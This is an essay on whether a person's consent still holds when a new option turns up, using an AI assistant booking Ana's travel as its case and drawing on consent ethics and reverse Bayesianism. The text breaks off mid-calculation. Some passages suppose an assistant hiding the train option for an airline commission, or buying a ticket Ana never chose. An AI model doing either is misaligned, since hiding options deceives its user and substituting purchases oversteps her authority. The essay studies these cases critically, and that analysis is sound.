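# Does consent survive when the consenting person becomes aware of new options?

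## What happens to consent when a new option appears

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it or exceed the authority of the person who receives it. Surgery would be an assault without the patient's consent, and an agent needs a client's consent to sign a contract in the client's name. But people consent with a limited set of alternatives in mind, and sometimes one they had never thought of turns up after they have agreed and before anyone has acted. Does the agreement still count? Philosophers of consent, decision theorists, doctors and lawyers have each worked on part of this question. It has become more pressing now that AI systems book, buy and negotiate for people, because these systems can find options faster than the people they work for can consider them.

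Suppose Ana has to get to a meeting in another city. She knows she could go by plane or coach, and she tells her AI assistant to book a flight rather than the coach. Before paying, the assistant finds a night train, which Ana had never considered. She has not withdrawn her instruction, but she also doesn't know about the new option. In the terms of agency law, Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The assistant's authority, its power to act for her, goes only as far as what she has agreed to, which is a flight. May the assistant now pay for one, or should it mention the train, or wait until she has decided again?

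AI agents already face versions of this problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that consent cannot stay static when agents carry out tasks in several steps. It describes an agent told to reserve a restaurant table. The agent gives the user's address to one provider, the reservation fails, and the agent then reaches a restaurant the user might have preferred. By then the agent has already shared the address, and the user's consent may have a different status for what the agent has done than for what remains.

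### Void consent and lapsed consent

Ana's instruction raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether her consent was valid when she gave it, and whether it still authorises the assistant's remaining actions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in bioethics requires that the person has the capacity to decide, has enough information and decides voluntarily. If one of these conditions is missing at the outset, the consent is void and never authorised anything. Sun (2025) holds in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that, for example, a patient who agrees to surgery without knowing enough about what the procedure involves has not consented at all. Lapsed consent was valid when the person gave it. It still covers what others did relying on it at the time, but it no longer authorises what they have yet to do. In either case, the remedy is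 fresh consent, which the same person gives after being told what has changed.

Suppose the assistant has already typed Ana's passport number into the airline's website when it finds the train. If her consent was void, the assistant should not have entered the number. If it has lapsed, entering the number was fine and only the payment has to wait.

There is little reason to call Ana's consent void. She was of sound mind, nobody pressured her, and she knew what a flight was. She didn't know all her alternatives, but if that made consent void, almost no consent would ever have been valid. Sun adds that people need more information when the stakes are higher, so a patient must know more about an operation than a customer about a haircut, and buying a plane ticket is closer to the haircut.

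The answer changes if the assistant already knew about the train when it asked Ana whether she wanted to fly or take the coach, and kept quiet, perhaps because airlines pay it a commission. In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha (2021) lists three requirements: the person must actually give consent, the consent must be valid, and the act must fall within its scope. Chadha counts consent obtained by coercion or deception as invalid, and deliberately leaving out an option looks a lot like deception. Ana knows equally little about the train in both versions of the story, so the answer depends on why she doesn't know.

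Whether valid consent persists is a separate question, which philosophers have mostly approached by looking at changes of mind. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, imagines Alfred, who asks a friend to pierce his ear but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. The friend may not go ahead, even knowing that Alfred will later say it would have been fine. Dougherty thinks this needs explaining, because consent could have worked like a promise, which nobody can take back at will. His explanation is that letting present dissent override past consent best serves people's interests, because it keeps them flexible and reduces mistakes about whether they consent.

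Sun's central case is Jessica, who tells her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a canyon swing if she can't bring herself to jump. Standing on the edge, she tells him not to, but he pushes her anyway. Sun argues that her consent was valid until she revoked it, and that by then she had learned something relevant, which was how it felt to stand there.

Ana's situation has the same gap between consent and action, but Jessica had the new knowledge herself and could say no. Here only the assistant knows about the train, so it can't lead Ana to change her mind. A rule about respecting dissent doesn't help the assistant, because Ana hasn't dissented, and her silence is poor evidence that she would still choose the flight.

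### Being uncertain and being unaware

Ana is uncertain whether her flight will leave on time. She can picture a delay but doesn't know whether there will be one. She is unaware of the train. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) makes the same distinction. Someone who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but doesn't know whether it occurs, while an event she is unaware of is not present to her mind at all. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, calls unawareness a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

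Taken literally, that might exclude Ana, since she surely knows that night trains exist. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* uses a broader definition, on which a person is aware of a possibility in a given decision if and only if she could factor it into that decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A person can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she forgot it, as well as because she lacks the concept. The book's examples include early industrialists, who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect, and someone who compares careers carefully but forgets to think about health. The broad definition seems right for consent, because what matters is whether Ana weighed the train when she chose, and she didn't, whatever she may know about railways in general.

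If she had thought of the train and assumed it was full, learning of a free berth would be ordinary news about an option she had already set aside. But she had not thought of the train, and the assistant can tell from "a flight rather than the coach" only how she ranks those two options, not where she would rank another.

### How a set of possibilities grows

Decision theorists usually model learning by conditionalisation, the central rule of Bayesian theory, in which a person's credences (degrees of belief) are probabilities. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson use an example to show what conditionalisation leaves out. Someone knows that her local cinema shows one foreign film each evening, but not which. She thinks the film will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. She thinks German is twice as likely as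 French and the two genres are equally likely in either language, so her credence is 1/3 in each German possibility and 1/6 in each French one.

Now she learns that tonight's film is a thriller. By conditionalisation she strikes out both comedies and scales up what remains until it sums to 1, which leaves 2/3 for a German thriller and 1/3 for a French one. The rule never does anything but strike out and scale up, so it cannot bring in a genre that she had not thought of:

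1. After she learns E, her credence in any possibility B becomes P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E).
2. "B and E" is never more probable than B, so if P(B) = 0, then P(B | E) = 0 as well.
3. A possibility outside her set starts with no credence (at best, zero), and nothing that she can learn within the set will give it any.

The set itself has to change to include a new genre. Steele and Stefánsson call this awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility one had never thought of, rather than learning whether a known possibility is true.

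Suppose the filmgoer realises that, because her French and German are poor, her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the film's language is. Each of her four possibilities splits into a hard version and an easy one, giving eight. This is refinement, awareness growth that divides known possibilities into finer ones. Suppose instead that she realises the film could be a drama. She adds French drama and German drama to the list, giving six, and discovers that her original four did not cover everything. This is expansion, awareness growth that adds possibilities outside those already considered. Another article, *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson 2022), defines refinement as bringing in a new property (here, difficulty) and expansion as bringing in a further value of a property the person already had in mind (here, genre).

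After the refinement, she has to divide the 1/3 credence she gave to a German thriller between its hard and easy versions. After the expansion, she has to give dramas some of the credence she had given to the other films. Conditionalisation doesn't determine how she should divide the 1/3 or how much credence dramas should get. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that the ratios among her old credences should stay the same, partly determines her new credences, although Steele and Stefánsson deny that it holds in general.

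The night train is an option Ana could take, unlike the drama, which is something that might be showing. Steele and Stefánsson mention unawareness of options but set it aside, remarking that their model is plausibly general enough to cover it. One way to include the train is to describe Ana's situation by states, each of which specifies the consequence of every option she knows of. In one state, for example, the flight would be late and the coach on time. Once she knows about the train, each state must also specify how the train would turn out, so each one splits, which is refinement. If the train could also lead to a consequence she had never thought of, such as waking up rested in the right city without having paid for a hotel, then there are new states that don't fall under any of the old ones, and her awareness has also expanded.

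In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the ordinary theory works well here after all if the person's set of possibilities includes a catch-all, "something other than what I have thought of". Someone given a wrapped book may think only of novels and poetry, but if the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect something else. When she later thinks of short stories, she divides "something else" into finer possibilities. On this view, all awareness growth is refinement. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can conceive of *all* the other ways the world might be, and they want a theory that also fits people who don't suspect that they have missed anything.

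De Canson's example does show that people can sometimes put a sensible credence on the unforeseen. It helps less with Ana. Had she thought "there may be some other way to get there", conditionalisation could have raised her credence in some other way, but it would not have told her how much of that credence belonged to a night train. And she thought of a flight and a coach and stopped there. (A similar dispute concerns whether standard models can represent unawareness in the first place. Many took a theorem by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini to prove that they cannot; *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem does not establish this, and that at most one of three notions of awareness causes trouble.)

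### What the assistant may conclude

There are three possible verdicts on Ana's consent:

- It stands, and the assistant may book the flight.
- It stands, but the assistant must tell her about the train.
- It has lapsed, and the assistant may not pay until she renews it.

If the assistant finds a train that arrives after Ana's meeting has ended, her consent to the flight still holds, and there is hardly any reason to mention the train. If the train is about as good as the plane and Ana can cancel the plane ticket until tomorrow, it seems reasonable to book the flight and tell her about the train. But her consent could lapse if, just before buying a nonrefundable plane ticket with her money, the assistant finds a train she would quite likely have preferred.

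The duty to tell without a duty to wait rests on a real distinction. Writing about consent to medical research, Chwang separates the disclosure that makes consent valid from more general standards for when people should pass information on. On his view, valid consent requires disclosing what the person needs to know in order to decide, and he rejects the rival test of what she would want to know. Chwang discusses consent at the moment it is given, but the same distinction can apply afterwards, since Ana might well want to hear about the train even if her agreement to the flight holds without it.

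*Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, says they should review a patient's decision immediately before treatment. This is particularly important in certain cases, including when new information about the benefits or risks of any option might make the patient choose differently. By that standard, learning about the train would be a reason to revisit Ana's decision only if it might change her choice.

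The assistant may not buy the train ticket instead under any of the verdicts, however sure it is that Ana would be pleased. Consent is limited in scope. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who permits one person to enter her home does not thereby permit another to. Sun describes a surgeon who is very good at predicting what patients will like and does cosmetic work on a man's nose after the man has refused it. The man loves the result, but Sun still holds that the surgeon seriously wronged him. Buying the ticket would be a smaller wrong, because Ana has not refused the train and a ticket matters much less than a nose, but the assistant would still be acting on a choice she never made.

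Asking Ana is not always safe either. Sun sets a high standard for giving consent and a low one for revoking it, because acting on someone's body without consent is wrong in a way that holding back after she has consented is not. But Sun limits this argument to high-stakes cases involving the body, and it is weaker when the task is a purchase. The last seat may sell while the assistant waits for a reply, and Ana did ask it to get her one. So the assistant has to work out first what she agreed to, then how the train changes the comparison she made and whether her beliefs about the flight and the coach still hold. It can only then decide whether to go ahead, tell her or ask her, using the standards of medicine and agency law as a guide.

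## Establishing what the person agreed to

Ana told her assistant to book a flight rather than the coach. People give instructions like that in passing, and the same words can express at least four different agreements:

- Permission for one act: "book this flight."
- A choice from a list: "of the plane and the coach, book the better one."
- A delegated goal: "get me there cheaply."
- A binding promise, perhaps to a colleague: "I'll be on that flight with you."

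If Ana gave permission for one act, buying a plane ticket, her permission doesn't cover the train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to an act "under a certain description", and "a plane ticket" doesn't describe a berth on a train. The assistant may buy only the flight, and only while her permission lasts.

A person can consent to several alternatives at once. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), imagines a nurse telling a patient that a doctor will pass a tube into his stomach to remove some cells. The patient is sure that the tube will carry a camera, as it did last time, but he can't be bothered to argue and consents to either. His consent to the removal of cells is valid, although he expects something else. In the same way, Ana can let the assistant choose between the plane and the coach without letting it choose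 the train. But if she asked for the better of the two because she thought they were the only options, the existence of the train undermines her reason for asking, even though it doesn't change what the assistant is authorized to do.

Consent to a goal may cover an option that nobody had thought of. If Ana said "get me there cheaply", and the train is cheaper and arrives in time, the assistant can buy the train ticket without asking her again. She agreed to the goal and left the means open, and a more expensive flight would now be a poor way to do what she asked.

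Even open-ended permission has limits, though. In another of Dougherty's examples, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain, because a punch isn't among the things people have in mind when they agree to a surprise. It is harder to say whether Cameron has consented if Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers contract, which Cameron had no idea was possible. Dougherty leans towards saying that nobody can consent to something so novel, although Taylor may still be allowed to do it because Cameron wanted a new experience. A night train is well within what Ana would expect from "get me there cheaply", but a free lift in a stranger's lorry probably isn't.

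Promises differ because Ana owes them to someone else and can't take them back at will. If she has promised a colleague to fly with him so they can prepare for the meeting, the train gives her a reason to ask him to release her, but it doesn't release her by itself (contract law has its own exceptions). She can change her instruction to the assistant whenever she likes, because it isn't a promise to the assistant, but cancelling the flight could still break her promise to her colleague.

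### Working out which agreement it was

"A flight rather than the coach" sounds like permission, or like a choice Ana has already made from a list. It could also be a loose way of saying "not the slow way", which is closer to a goal. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that consent covers what the two parties have successfully communicated to each other. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers can convey more than their words literally mean because listeners assume the speaker is being cooperative.

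Their test case is a doctor who wants to take a sample of muscle from a patient called Vincent and asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm. He pictures the kind used for drawing blood. The doctor's needle is much wider, and he would have refused if he had known. What he has agreed to depends on how each of them understood "needle":

- If he took it to mean any medical needle and she meant the wide one, he has consented to the wide one, whatever he was picturing.
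- If he took it to mean a blood-drawing needle and she meant any medical needle, he has consented only to a blood-drawing needle.
- If he took it to mean a blood-drawing needle and she meant the wide one, he has consented to nothing.

Suppose Ana had said only "get me a ticket for Thursday" and meant a plane ticket. If the assistant understood her to mean any ticket at all, it has authority to buy a plane ticket, but if it understood her to mean a train ticket, it has no authority to buy either. But the assistant can check what she meant only by looking at what she wrote, what she has done before and what people usually mean. Millum and Bromwich accept that sometimes only further inquiry reveals a misunderstanding, and that someone with good reason to think consent is valid may act permissibly even when it isn't.

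Context also rules out things that the words allow. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to a thin needle and a small amount. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), say that a nurse who removed two pints and then cited the patient's words as permission would be deliberately misconstruing them. An assistant told to get Ana there "cheaply" would be misconstruing the instruction in much the same way if it put her on five local buses.

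### Carrying on or substituting

Once the train becomes an option, the assistant may still buy the flight only if Ana's earlier permission remains in force. It may buy the train instead only if she gave permission that covers the train, which permission for a flight never does. Doubts about the flight don't supply that permission. If her consent to the flight has lapsed and she never delegated a goal, the assistant may buy neither ticket.

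Predicting Ana's answer doesn't help either, just as it didn't help Sun's surgeon. In a milder example from Millum and Bromwich, a borrower correctly predicts that a friend will lend him a car, but takes it without waiting for the answer, and the friend is outraged.

Theron Pummer's *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility* offers a better argument for substitution. A trolley is about to kill five people. You could save them by turning it onto a bystander, which would kill him, or by hurling him at it, which would leave him paralysed. Most people think that turning the trolley is permissible if it is the only way to save the five, but that hurling the man is not permissible even if it is the only way. When both are possible, they think that hurling him is permissible and turning the trolley is not. Pummer's explanation is that although the man may not consent to being harmed, he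 would probably consent to being hurled *rather than* run over. So a new option can make something permissible that wasn't before, and perhaps Ana's likely preference for the train over the flight makes it permissible to buy the train ticket.

Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, criticises Pummer's explanation. Even if Pummer is right, the argument doesn't carry over to Ana. In the rescue case, five people will die unless someone acts at once, and the bystander will be harmed if they are saved. Ordinarily, nobody has to buy Ana a ticket in the next ten minutes, and she can answer a message.

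The idea that consent is contrastive poses a stronger challenge to the decision to carry on. *Consent and Concepts* (Hodges 2020) defends a contrastive account of claims about consent, and *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024) argues that people consent to one thing rather than another. Enoch uses this to explain why someone's consent is invalid when he hands money to a robber under threat, but may be valid when he hires a bodyguard because of the same threat. On this view, if Ana consented to a flight rather than a coach, she has not, strictly speaking, consented to a flight rather than a train.

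If this made Ana's permission defective, almost everyone's permission would be defective too. Enoch's view doesn't require that conclusion, because he thinks only the morally relevant contrast matters, and that this contrast depends on what the parties were entitled to from each other. On that approach, the main contrast for Ana is plausibly between having the assistant spend her money on a flight and having it leave her money alone, and she did consider that. So contrastive consent gives the assistant a reason to examine the comparison she made, but doesn't show that her permission was defective all along.

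### What Ana had to understand

Ana knew what a flight was, but she may also have needed to know what else she could have done. Research ethics codes tend to assume that, for their consent to be valid, people must understand whatever others ought to tell them, which usually includes the alternatives. Millum and Bromwich call this the standard view and think that few people really believe it. They cite a study of US cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already proven best for their type of cancer and another 40% were unsure. If the standard view were right, much medical research would be proceeding without valid consent, and one would expect more of an outcry.

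On their own view, a person must understand three things to consent at all: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. A patient who thinks the doctor wants to "draw" his blood with a pencil has not agreed to a needle. But he could agree to the needle without knowing its risks, just as people lend a car for an hour without asking what the borrower will use it for. Ana knew she was authorising a flight, so she easily meets these conditions, whether or not she knew about the train.

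Their separate rule about disclosure makes that less lenient than it sounds. The person asking for consent must share a piece of information if and only if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the other person's decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The rule is meant to prevent her from controlling someone's decision by choosing which facts they get to weigh, not to produce understanding.

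Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, argue for this separation using the example of a drug with four risks, A to D. Two researchers each disclose A and B and warn that there may be other risks. The first knows only about A and B, but the second also knows about C. It seems clear that the first researcher's volunteer gives valid consent and the second's does not. Since both volunteers understand the same things, a lack of understanding can't be what makes the second volunteer's consent invalid.

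Defenders of the standard view might say that volunteers must understand everything relevant to their decision, but then nobody could consent to an experimental drug. Defenders might instead require volunteers to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. That gives the right verdicts, but it doesn't explain why what the researcher knows should affect whether volunteers know what they are agreeing to.

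Dougherty also separates disclosure from understanding, but he sets a stricter standard for each. His argument about disclosure starts with a case in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian gets hurt taking a short cut through the site. The officials can say "you chose to walk there" only if they took reasonable steps to warn people. More generally, if someone has a duty to help you decide, and their failure to do so explains your choice, they can't use that choice to justify what they do to you.

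Dougherty uses the example of a refugee trapped in a partly destroyed shelter to show how much a person must understand to give valid consent. A medic can pull her out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses and kills her first. He could also prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush her foot. They share no language, so the medic uses gestures, which convey only that he could move her. She gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done everything he could to inform her, so he has not failed in any duty to disclose. But Dougherty denies that her thumbs-up is valid consent, because she doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. Dougherty concludes that a person must be in a good enough position to decide, which includes knowing about the alternatives and the major risks and benefits.

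In a 2021 comment on a University at Buffalo page, Stephen Kershnar objects that calling the required amount of information "reasonable" begs the question. Dougherty does offer a rationale, which is that consent should protect people from unwanted interference without making it too hard for them to deal with one another. This doesn't set a precise threshold, but it fits Sun's point that people need more information when the stakes are higher.

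Some of this disagreement comes from two models of what consent is for. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat informed consent as autonomous authorisation, so they focus on how well the person understood and controlled her decision. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer prefer a model of fair transactions, which gives more weight to how the parties treat each other. In an example of theirs that Millum and Bromwich discuss, a woman mishears a request to borrow her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower, and agrees. Miller and Wertheimer care less about whether she consented than about whether the borrower is justified in taking the blower, and they think he is. Millum and Bromwich reply that the validity of consent still matters when someone can undo the transaction. If he had asked to keep the blower, she would have grounds for wanting it back.

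The autonomy and fairness models give different results for Ana before the assistant finds the train. Under the autonomy model, her choice is already slightly worse because she doesn't know about the train, but under the fairness model, the assistant does nothing unfair by relying on her instruction. Once the assistant knows about the train, saying nothing is harder to defend under either model.

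### When not knowing about an alternative makes consent void

#### Nobody knew

Suppose the night train is a new service that the railway decided to run after Ana gave her instruction. The refugee's case is the best argument for calling Ana's consent void anyway. The medic was blameless and the refugee's consent still failed, so it seems that ignorance alone can void consent.

But the medic knew about the options that the refugee was missing. Dougherty's principle applies when one person knows that another is making a choice because she isn't in a good enough position to make it, and the assistant didn't know that. Dougherty also compares two researchers who give patients radium enemas without mentioning that radioactivity is dangerous, one in 1900 who doesn't know of the danger and one in 2000 who does. Only the researcher in 2000 violates a duty to disclose.

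*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), which is about AI agents that act for users, gives a stricter rule. Its criteria for consent include that the person's beliefs are "true and complete", which it later explains as having true beliefs that include the relevant facts. That explanation makes the rule more workable, but if "relevant" covers facts that nobody has discovered, the rule is still too strict, because it would exclude valid consent such as Ana's.

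Dougherty's principle may have a further consequence, which he doesn't discuss. When the assistant finds the train, it learns what Ana didn't know when she chose. If that information was important enough, the assistant can no longer use her earlier choice to justify the purchase, although it could have an hour before. Her consent would then have lapsed, rather than being void. A slightly nicer journey wouldn't be enough, since the threshold for buying a ticket is low.

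#### The assistant could easily have found out

Suppose instead that the train has run for years, but the assistant searched only for the plane and the coach and offered Ana those. The two accounts conflict in this case. Bromwich and Millum consider a researcher who tells a volunteer every risk she knows about but has missed one that the medical literature has widely reported. She has failed in her professional duty to keep up with the literature, and has wronged the volunteer. But his consent may still be valid, because she knew no more about the risk than he did, so her ignorance gave her no control over his decision.

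Dougherty extends the duty to disclose to whatever the person asking for consent can reasonably be expected to know, so on his view carelessness can void consent. He thinks Bromwich and Millum put too much weight on control. If a professor lazily writes a misleading course description, the students can complain that this negligence improperly influenced their choice, even though the professor didn't control or defraud them.

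Bromwich and Millum's view could reward assistants for not looking, though not when the ignorance is wilful. They count wilful ignorance as control, so a researcher who chooses not to learn something she has reason to think relevant invalidates consent. Dougherty's view seems better on honest carelessness, at least when the person was relying on someone else to search. If Ana asked "what are my options?" and got an incomplete list, the assistant's failure shaped her choice. If she told it to book a flight, it had much less of a duty to look for trains. In either case, the failure invalidates her consent only if it explains her choice. If she would have flown anyway, her consent stands, even though the assistant was negligent.

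#### The assistant knew and kept silent

Bromwich and Millum, like Dougherty, hold that consent can be void when the other party withheld something relevant. Good intentions don't change this. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients without telling them what the cells were, partly to spare them anxiety. The researchers' worry about how patients would react to the word "cancer" was evidence that the patients would have found the information relevant. An assistant that doesn't mention the train to Ana because it wants to spare her another decision could be criticized for the same reason, though far less is at stake.

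Ana understood what she was agreeing to and got it, but that was also true of the volunteer who heard about only two of the three known risks, so it doesn't by itself show that her consent was valid. A more serious objection is that control comes in degrees. Bromwich and Millum concede that a little illegitimate control might leave consent valid, and they don't say how much would invalidate it. Not telling Ana about a train that costs the same and takes twice as long may be disrespectful without invalidating her consent.

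Some omissions do not invalidate consent. Millum and Bromwich imagine a cancer patient who would refuse to join a trial if he knew that its lead investigator had a bushy beard. His doctor has no reason to expect this, so his consent is valid even though she never mentioned the beard. It would also be valid if she had deliberately concealed a risk he already knew about, because her attempt to control his decision would have failed. So the assistant's silence does not invalidate Ana's consent if she had already considered the train, or if nothing suggested that she would care about it.

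People can also choose not to hear about other options. Dougherty compares this with ticking a box to say that one has read the terms and conditions. If they were of reasonable length, someone who ticks the box without reading them is responsible for not knowing what they contain. Ana could say "I'm sure there are other ways to get there, just book the flight", and she would have little to complain about later. But Dougherty thinks that people can take responsibility for their ignorance in this way only if they are aware that there may be other options. The refugee can't, because she has no idea that she is missing any.

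If the assistant earns a commission from airlines, it may have to disclose that as well. On Dougherty's view, whether hiding the commission voids Ana's consent depends on why the duty to disclose it exists. A politician who hides a donation breaks a duty to the public, but a neighbour who invites him to dinner without knowing about the donation has still validly consented to having him in the house. A researcher who hides tobacco funding from a volunteer with strong views about tobacco may be failing in a duty to help the volunteer decide. Ana relies on the assistant to compare ways of travelling, so its commission looks more like the tobacco funding than the politician's donation.

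### The power to withdraw

Ana can cancel the instruction at any time before the assistant pays. If her consent was valid, it may seem that she needs no further protection and that we can assume the instruction stands until she cancels it. Medical research relies heavily on a similar power. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, requires that volunteers be told of their right to withdraw at any time without reprisal.

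But a power like that helps only someone who knows she has a reason to use it. Ana doesn't know that yet, so she would stay silent whether or not she preferred the train.

The control argument applies here too. The assistant now knows something relevant, and Ana would probably expect to hear it. If it keeps quiet, it controls whether she gets to reconsider her original decision. Millum and Bromwich developed their account for the moment when someone asks for consent, so applying it here extends it. They come close to the same point in a footnote to their 2021 article. There they reject a version of the standard view because it would let a researcher who learned of a new risk before the trial began keep it to herself, which they call "clearly implausible".

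Timing also matters because, as Millum and Bromwich note, people can take back some kinds of consent only up to a certain point. For a nonrefundable ticket, that point is when the payment goes through. If the assistant tells Ana about the train a minute after that, she will have the information she needed, but too late to act on it.

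## Calculating what the new option changes

To judge whether hearing about the night train might change Ana's choice, the assistant has to work out how much of her comparison between the flight and the coach still holds when the train is a third option.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models how a person's beliefs and preferences carry over when she becomes aware of something new. A follow-up by the same economists, *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), quotes Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint about the theory of consumer choice. Lancaster wrote that, in that theory, even a complete map of someone's preferences among existing goods revealed nothing about her preferences once a new good appeared. In Karni and Vierø's model, the old preferences do reveal something about the new ones, but not enough to determine which ticket Ana would want.

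The calculations below concern what Ana would believe if she knew what the assistant knows. They can show whether she has a reason to reconsider.

### Options, consequences and states

The model starts with two finite sets. F contains the options the person knows she could take, which Karni and Vierø call feasible acts. C contains the consequences she knows those options could have. For Ana, F is {flight, coach} and C is {on time, late}.

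A state is a function from F to C. It assigns one consequence to every option, so anyone who knew which state was the true one would have nothing left to be uncertain about. Two options and two consequences make four states, and in general m options and n consequences make n^m. Suppose Ana's probabilities are as follows:

| State | Flight | Coach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | on time | on time | 0.5 |
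| Flight only | on time | late | 0.3 |
| Coach only | late | on time | 0.1 |
| Neither | late | late | 0.1 |

Suppose also that arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late is worth 0. An option's score is its expected utility, which is the value of its consequence in each state multiplied by the probability of that state, summed over all the states. The flight is on time in the first two states, so it scores 100 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 80. The coach is on time in the first and third, so it scores 100 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 60. On these numbers, Ana was right to choose the flight.

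Karni and Vierø build the list of states out of options and consequences, whereas most decision theorists take the list as given. This lets them model discoveries, since adding an option or a consequence produces a new list of states.

They don't suppose that people carry such numbers around in their heads. Like many economists, they derive a person's probabilities and values from her preferences. A preference between two tickets is too little to go on, so they also consider "conceivable acts", which are bets on how the real options will turn out. One such bet is an imaginary ticket that gets Ana there on time if the flight is late and otherwise gives her a 50% chance of being on time. Nobody sells that ticket, but she could say whether she would rather have it than a seat on the coach. If her preferences over all such bets obey the usual axioms of expected utility theory, they determine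 a unique set of probabilities, and they determine her values once someone has picked a zero and a unit. (The axioms require, for instance, that her preferences are complete and transitive, and that mixing two bets with the same third bet never reverses their order.)

A state is null if she can describe it but gives it no probability. The others are feasible, as all four of Ana's are.

In practice the assistant has seen one instruction and perhaps a few earlier trips, so it could only guess at the figures in the table. The results that don't depend on those figures will be more useful to it.

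### What carries over

Ana's old preferences cover bets on the old states, and her new preferences cover bets on a larger set of states. The axioms of expected utility theory apply to her old and new preferences separately, so Karni and Vierø add axioms that connect the two.

Invariant risk preferences requires Ana to keep her ranking of lotteries over the old consequences. If she preferred a 70% chance of being on time to a 60% chance before she heard about the train, she still does. Her values for the old consequences can therefore stay the same, with "on time" at 100 and "late" at 0. *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences* (Dominiak and Tserenjigmid, 2018) proved that the model doesn't need to assume this separately, because it follows from Karni and Vierø's consistency axiom and expected utility theory. There is a little evidence that people behave this way. *Confidence in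 the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment by Ma and Schipper that failed to reject invariant risk preferences. The test was fairly gentle, because the participants only became aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries.

Awareness consistency deals with new consequences. It requires Ana to rank two bets as she did before the discovery if they have the same result in every new state, even if they differ in the old ones. Karni and Vierø compare this with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two acts should not depend on what they have in common.

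Projection consistency deals with new options, which divide each old state into several finer ones. If two bets differ on two of the old states, Ana must rank them as she ranks two bets that differ in the same way on the corresponding groups of finer states.

None of these axioms mentions probabilities, but together with expected utility theory they have a definite consequence for them. Here is the argument for a new consequence, using two of Ana's states:

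1. Imagine a ticket that gets her there on time in the "flight only" state and late in every other. It scores 0.3 × 100 = 30. Imagine another that gives her a 60% chance of being on time in the "both on time" state and makes her late in every other. It scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, so she is indifferent between them.
2. Now she discovers a new consequence, which adds new states. Extend both tickets so that they make her late in all the new states. The tickets agree there, so by awareness consistency she is still indifferent.
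3. The new states add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. What remains is 100 × new P(flight only) = 60 × new P(both on time).
4. So the new probability of "flight only" is 0.6 times the new probability of "both on time". The old ratio was 0.3 / 0.5, which is also 0.6.

The same argument works for any two feasible states, which gives the ratio rule. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because becoming aware reverses a Bayesian update. If Ana conditionalised her new probabilities on the old states, as though she had learned that nothing new would happen, she would get her old probabilities back.

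Karni and Vierø prove a version of the rule for each of three discoveries. In these formulas, s and t are any two states that were feasible beforehand:

- *A new option.* Each old state s becomes a group of finer states, E(s), and old P(s) / old P(t) = new P(E(s)) / new P(E(t)). One of their examples is the invention of option trading, which gave investors a new way of making gains and losses that they already knew about.
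- *A new consequence.* The old states remain, with new ones beside them, and old P(s) / old P(t) = new P(s) / new P(t). Columbus could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent.
- *A new link.* A known option turns out to be capable of having a known consequence that the person had thought impossible for it. Some null states become feasible, and again old P(s) / old P(t) = new P(s) / new P(t). French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the mosquitoes breeding in the water spread yellow fever.

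*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants did not systematically depart from the rule when the changed situation still contained elements of the old one. When participants had reason to think that the whole regime might have changed, they eventually gave up their old beliefs altogether. So the rule is a reasonable first guess about what Ana would think, at least if the discovery doesn't give her a reason to doubt her old beliefs, as it sometimes does.

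### A new option: the train

Adding the train to F gives three options, each with two possible consequences, so there are now 2^3 = 8 states. Each of Ana's four old states splits in two, depending on whether the train is on time or late. What happens to the scores of the flight and the coach?

1. By the ratio rule, the four groups keep their relative sizes. Their new probabilities are therefore 0.5k, 0.3k, 0.1k and 0.1k for some number k.
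2. Every new state belongs to exactly one group, because the train must be either on time or late whatever the plane and the coach do. So the four groups together have probability 1.
3. The old probabilities also added up to 1, so k = 1, and each group has exactly the probability that its old state had.
4. The flight is on time throughout the first two groups and still scores 100 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 80. The coach is on time throughout the first and third and still scores 60.

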